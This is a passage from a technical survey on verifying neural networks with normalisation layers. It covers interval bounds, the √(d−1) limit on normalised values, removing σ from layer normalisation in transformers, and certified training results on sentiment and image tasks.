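Part of this error is easy to remove. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and *STR-Cert* (2024), a paper on certifying text-recognition networks, writes it as multiplication by the identity minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/d. The subtraction can therefore be merged with the affine layer before it. For (1, 3), x₁ − μ equals (x₁ − x₂)/2, which lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so the output interval shrinks to [−3, −0.33]. This matrix lets some terms cancel, which BN's diagonal matrix does not. The improvement shrinks as d grows. For independent features of equal radius r, the radius of xᵢ − μ is 2r without merging and 2r(1 − 1/d) with it, which is half as large for two features but only 0.1% smaller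 for 768.

The two-feature example also exaggerates the looseness. In a wide layer, much of the extra width is real, because the other features can move μ and σ without moving xᵢ. Suppose half the features are 1, half are 3, and the radius is 0.05. As in the batch of four, the interval rule then gives the first output an interval about three times as wide as with fixed statistics. The true range, about [−1.11, −0.90], is about twice as wide as with fixed statistics, so about half of the widening is real. For small radii, the rule gives an output radius of about (2 + |zᵢ|) · r/σ, compared with r/σ for fixed statistics. The interval becomes very wide as r approaches s, because the smallest σ then approaches zero.

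Root-mean-square normalisation is easier to bound when the features stay away from zero. For the input (1, 3) with radius 0.5, the average square lies between 3.25 and 7.25, so IBP bounds the first output by [0.19, 0.83]. The true range is [0.20, 0.73]. But if the intervals of all the features contain zero, the denominator can come close to zero too.

### A limit that holds for every input

The limit on the values in a normalised batch also applies to the d features of one input. The normalised values sum to 0 and their squares sum to at most d, so for any zₖ the other d − 1 values sum to −zₖ and their squares sum to at most d − zₖ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of d − 1 numbers is at most d − 1 times the sum of their squares, so

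zₖ² ≤ (d − 1)(d − zₖ²)

Collecting the zₖ² terms gives d · zₖ² ≤ d(d − 1), so |zₖ| ≤ √(d − 1). Equality holds when all the other features are equal. For two features the bound is 1, which cuts the interval [−4, 0] to [−1, 0]. With the merged mean, the interval becomes [−1, −0.33].

Root-mean-square normalisation lacks the zero-sum property, so its limit is √d. The limits are generous for layers of realistic size, where a typical z is around 1:

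| Layer | Numbers normalised together | Example | Largest possible size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | All features of one token | 768 features | 27.7 |
| Root-mean-square normalisation | All features of one token | 768 features | 27.7 |
| Instance normalisation | One channel of one image | 32×32 grid | 32.0 |
| Group normalisation | Several channels of one image | 8 channels, 32×32 grid | 90.5 |

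Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the limit on normalised values to study the inner workings of transformers. An attention head lets each token collect information from other tokens, using weights that sum to 1. Researchers often describe what a head does after looking at one input at a time, and Zhang and colleagues try to prove that the description still holds when the input varies slightly. Their method tracks sets of activations as polynomials in shared variables, so it keeps much of the dependence between activations that IBP discards. In a small two-layer transformer, they measured the average width of the output bounds with and without the limit, and also tested the constraint that attention weights sum to 1.

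| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 63.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Polynomial sets, no constraints | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| With the layer normalisation limit | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| With the attention constraint | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| With both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The limit has no effect at the smallest radius, but it keeps the interval widths from exploding at the larger ones. The widths level off because the limit doesn't depend on ε or on the depth of the network. An interval that has reached the limit gives no information about the perturbation, because it contains every value the layer can produce.

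### Removing the division

The other response is to change the layer so that it is easy to bound. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, a paper that predates the CNN7 experiments and shares their first author, dropped σ from layer normalisation, which leaves

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μ) + βᵢ

They found linear bounds to be loose for the standard layer. Their method bounds σ from below using a lower bound on each (xᵢ − μ)², which is 0 whenever the range of xᵢ − μ contains zero. If this happens for many features, the lower bound on σ is tiny and the output bounds are very wide.

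The networks classify reviews as positive or negative. One word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) may move within a ball. A binary search finds the largest radius of this ball that can be certified. The researchers searched the vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changes the prediction. The table gives the certified ℓ∞ radius as a share of the distance to that word, averaged over ten test sentences.

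| Data set and depth | Accuracy: standard / mean only / no layer normalisation | Certified share: standard / mean only / no layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% / 91.5% / 91.4% | 0.17% / 27% / 32% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% / 91.5% / 91.5% | 0.013% / 8% / 9% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% / 83.2% / 83.0% | 0.12% / 32% / 32% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% / 83.5% / 83.5% | 0.019% / 23% / 23% |

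The share is a fairer measure than the radius, which rose from 0.005 to 0.043 for the one-layer Yelp network, because the two networks' embeddings differ in scale. The standard network normalises its embeddings immediately, which cancels their scale, so they can lie much further apart without making it more robust. The nearest harmful word was on average 3.07 away in the standard network and 0.155 away in the modified one.

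Dropping σ hardly changed accuracy in these networks. But networks with no layer normalisation did about as well on both measures. The experiment therefore shows that dividing by σ harms certification, but it does not show that subtracting the mean is useful. It also provides little evidence about deep transformers, which may need the division to train well.

Removing σ doesn't make IBP work well on transformers either. On Yelp, the average ℓ∞ radius that IBP certified for the modified networks was 0.00031 with one layer, 0.00000022 with two and 0.0000000007 with three. Linear bounds gave certified radii of 0.043, 0.013 and 0.006. Much of the remaining looseness comes from attention, which multiplies perturbed activations together.

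Later work has kept the modified layer. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tighten the linear bounds for the products inside attention and certify radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's in six-layer networks. Their standard transformers still leave the variance out of the normalisation, so the gain comes only from the tighter attention bounds.

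A network can also keep the division but make σ a constant, as in test-mode BN. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this to a trained language model of GPT-2 size. During 5,000 fine-tuning steps, it replaces the model's 25 normalisation layers one after another with affine maps that use a fixed standard deviation. It then folds each map into the layer that follows. The loss on held-out text was 3.2056, which is 0.0087 higher than with layer normalisation. This raises perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 1%.

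This is good evidence that a language model of this size can do without σ after training. It is weaker evidence about doing without σ from the start of training. The team trained a model from scratch with an alternative layer called BandNorm, and its loss was 0.1124 higher than that of the folded model. Equivalent networks also seemed to disagree after folding because low-precision arithmetic rounded them differently, so the team runs its verification in higher precision.

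### Keeping the layer

Fewer methods bound the original layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ladner and colleagues had already applied polynomial sets to transformers in a 2025 paper, but found that propagating the sets layer by layer was intractable at the scale of the language model BERT. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear map around the clean input, plus an error term.

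They report how often each method can prove that a head's most-attended token stays the same. For the second layer of a small BERT model at ε = 0.002, their method succeeds in 92.5% of cases and IBP in 3.8%. For the second layer of GPT-2 at ε = 0.001, their method succeeds in 47.9% and IBP in 26.9%. Attacks found no change in 95.0% of cases for BERT and 78.1% for GPT-2, so the method comes close to the best possible result only on BERT. These perturbations are also small, with radii of 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

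Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound, but those for layers beyond the first rely on an error term that they estimate from 30 sampled points and enlarge by a factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests. A formula gives a guaranteed error bound, but on a small four-layer model the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound, so using the bound would presumably certify far less. The certificates beyond the first layer are therefore strong evidence of stability, but not proofs in the sense used for CNN7.

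*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) stays closer to plain IBP. It covers neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, for example the forces on a system to the solution of its equations. The method keeps the normalisation layers and, when the mean and σ depend on the perturbed input, encloses both in intervals, much as in the rule above. The paper applies the bounds to already trained networks, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn to keep those intervals narrow.

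### Certified training with layer normalisation

None of the works in this section uses IBP to train a network through a layer that divides by its own varying σ. The nearest case is a one-layer transformer in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind auto_LiRPA. That paper also removes the variance from the transformer's layer normalisation. The transformer classifies the sentiment of sentences in which an attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms. The table compares it with an LSTM, an older type of language network. Certified accuracy is for six replaced words, and the certified-training rows are averages over five seeds.

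| Network and training | Accuracy on original sentences | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training, IBP bounds | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, IBP training | 78.4 ± 0.34% | 76.6 ± 0.30% |
| Transformer, IBP with linear bounds at the output | 78.5 ± 0.08% | 77.4 ± 0.19% |
| LSTM, IBP training | 79.8 ± 1.09% | 76.2 ± 1.67% |

IBP training raised certified accuracy from almost nothing to within two points of the accuracy on the original sentences, so a transformer can adapt to interval bounds when its normalisation is affine. The IBP-trained transformer has the same certified accuracy for one replaced word as for six, because IBP has to give every word an interval that covers all its synonyms and can't use the limit on how many words change at once.

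A comparison with BN networks reveals little about the effect of layer normalisation. In the same paper, plain IBP training of CNN7 with BN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 gave 42.05% natural and 30.44% certified accuracy, a gap of 11.6 points compared with 1.8 for the transformer. But the transformer has one layer and chooses between two classes, and its attacker can only swap synonyms, so the difference between the gaps reflects the tasks at least as much as the normalisation. A fair test would replace the BN layers of CNN7 with group or layer normalisation and leave everything else unchanged.

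Such a network might be hard to train. At full radius, the intervals in an untrained CNN7 are so wide that the smallest σ would be close to zero and many outputs would reach the limit of √(d − 1), which is 22.6 for the 512 units of the hidden linear layer. An interval at the limit stays the same when the earlier weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for narrowing the bounds. Raising ε gradually from zero could help if training keeps r well below s at every layer as the box grows.
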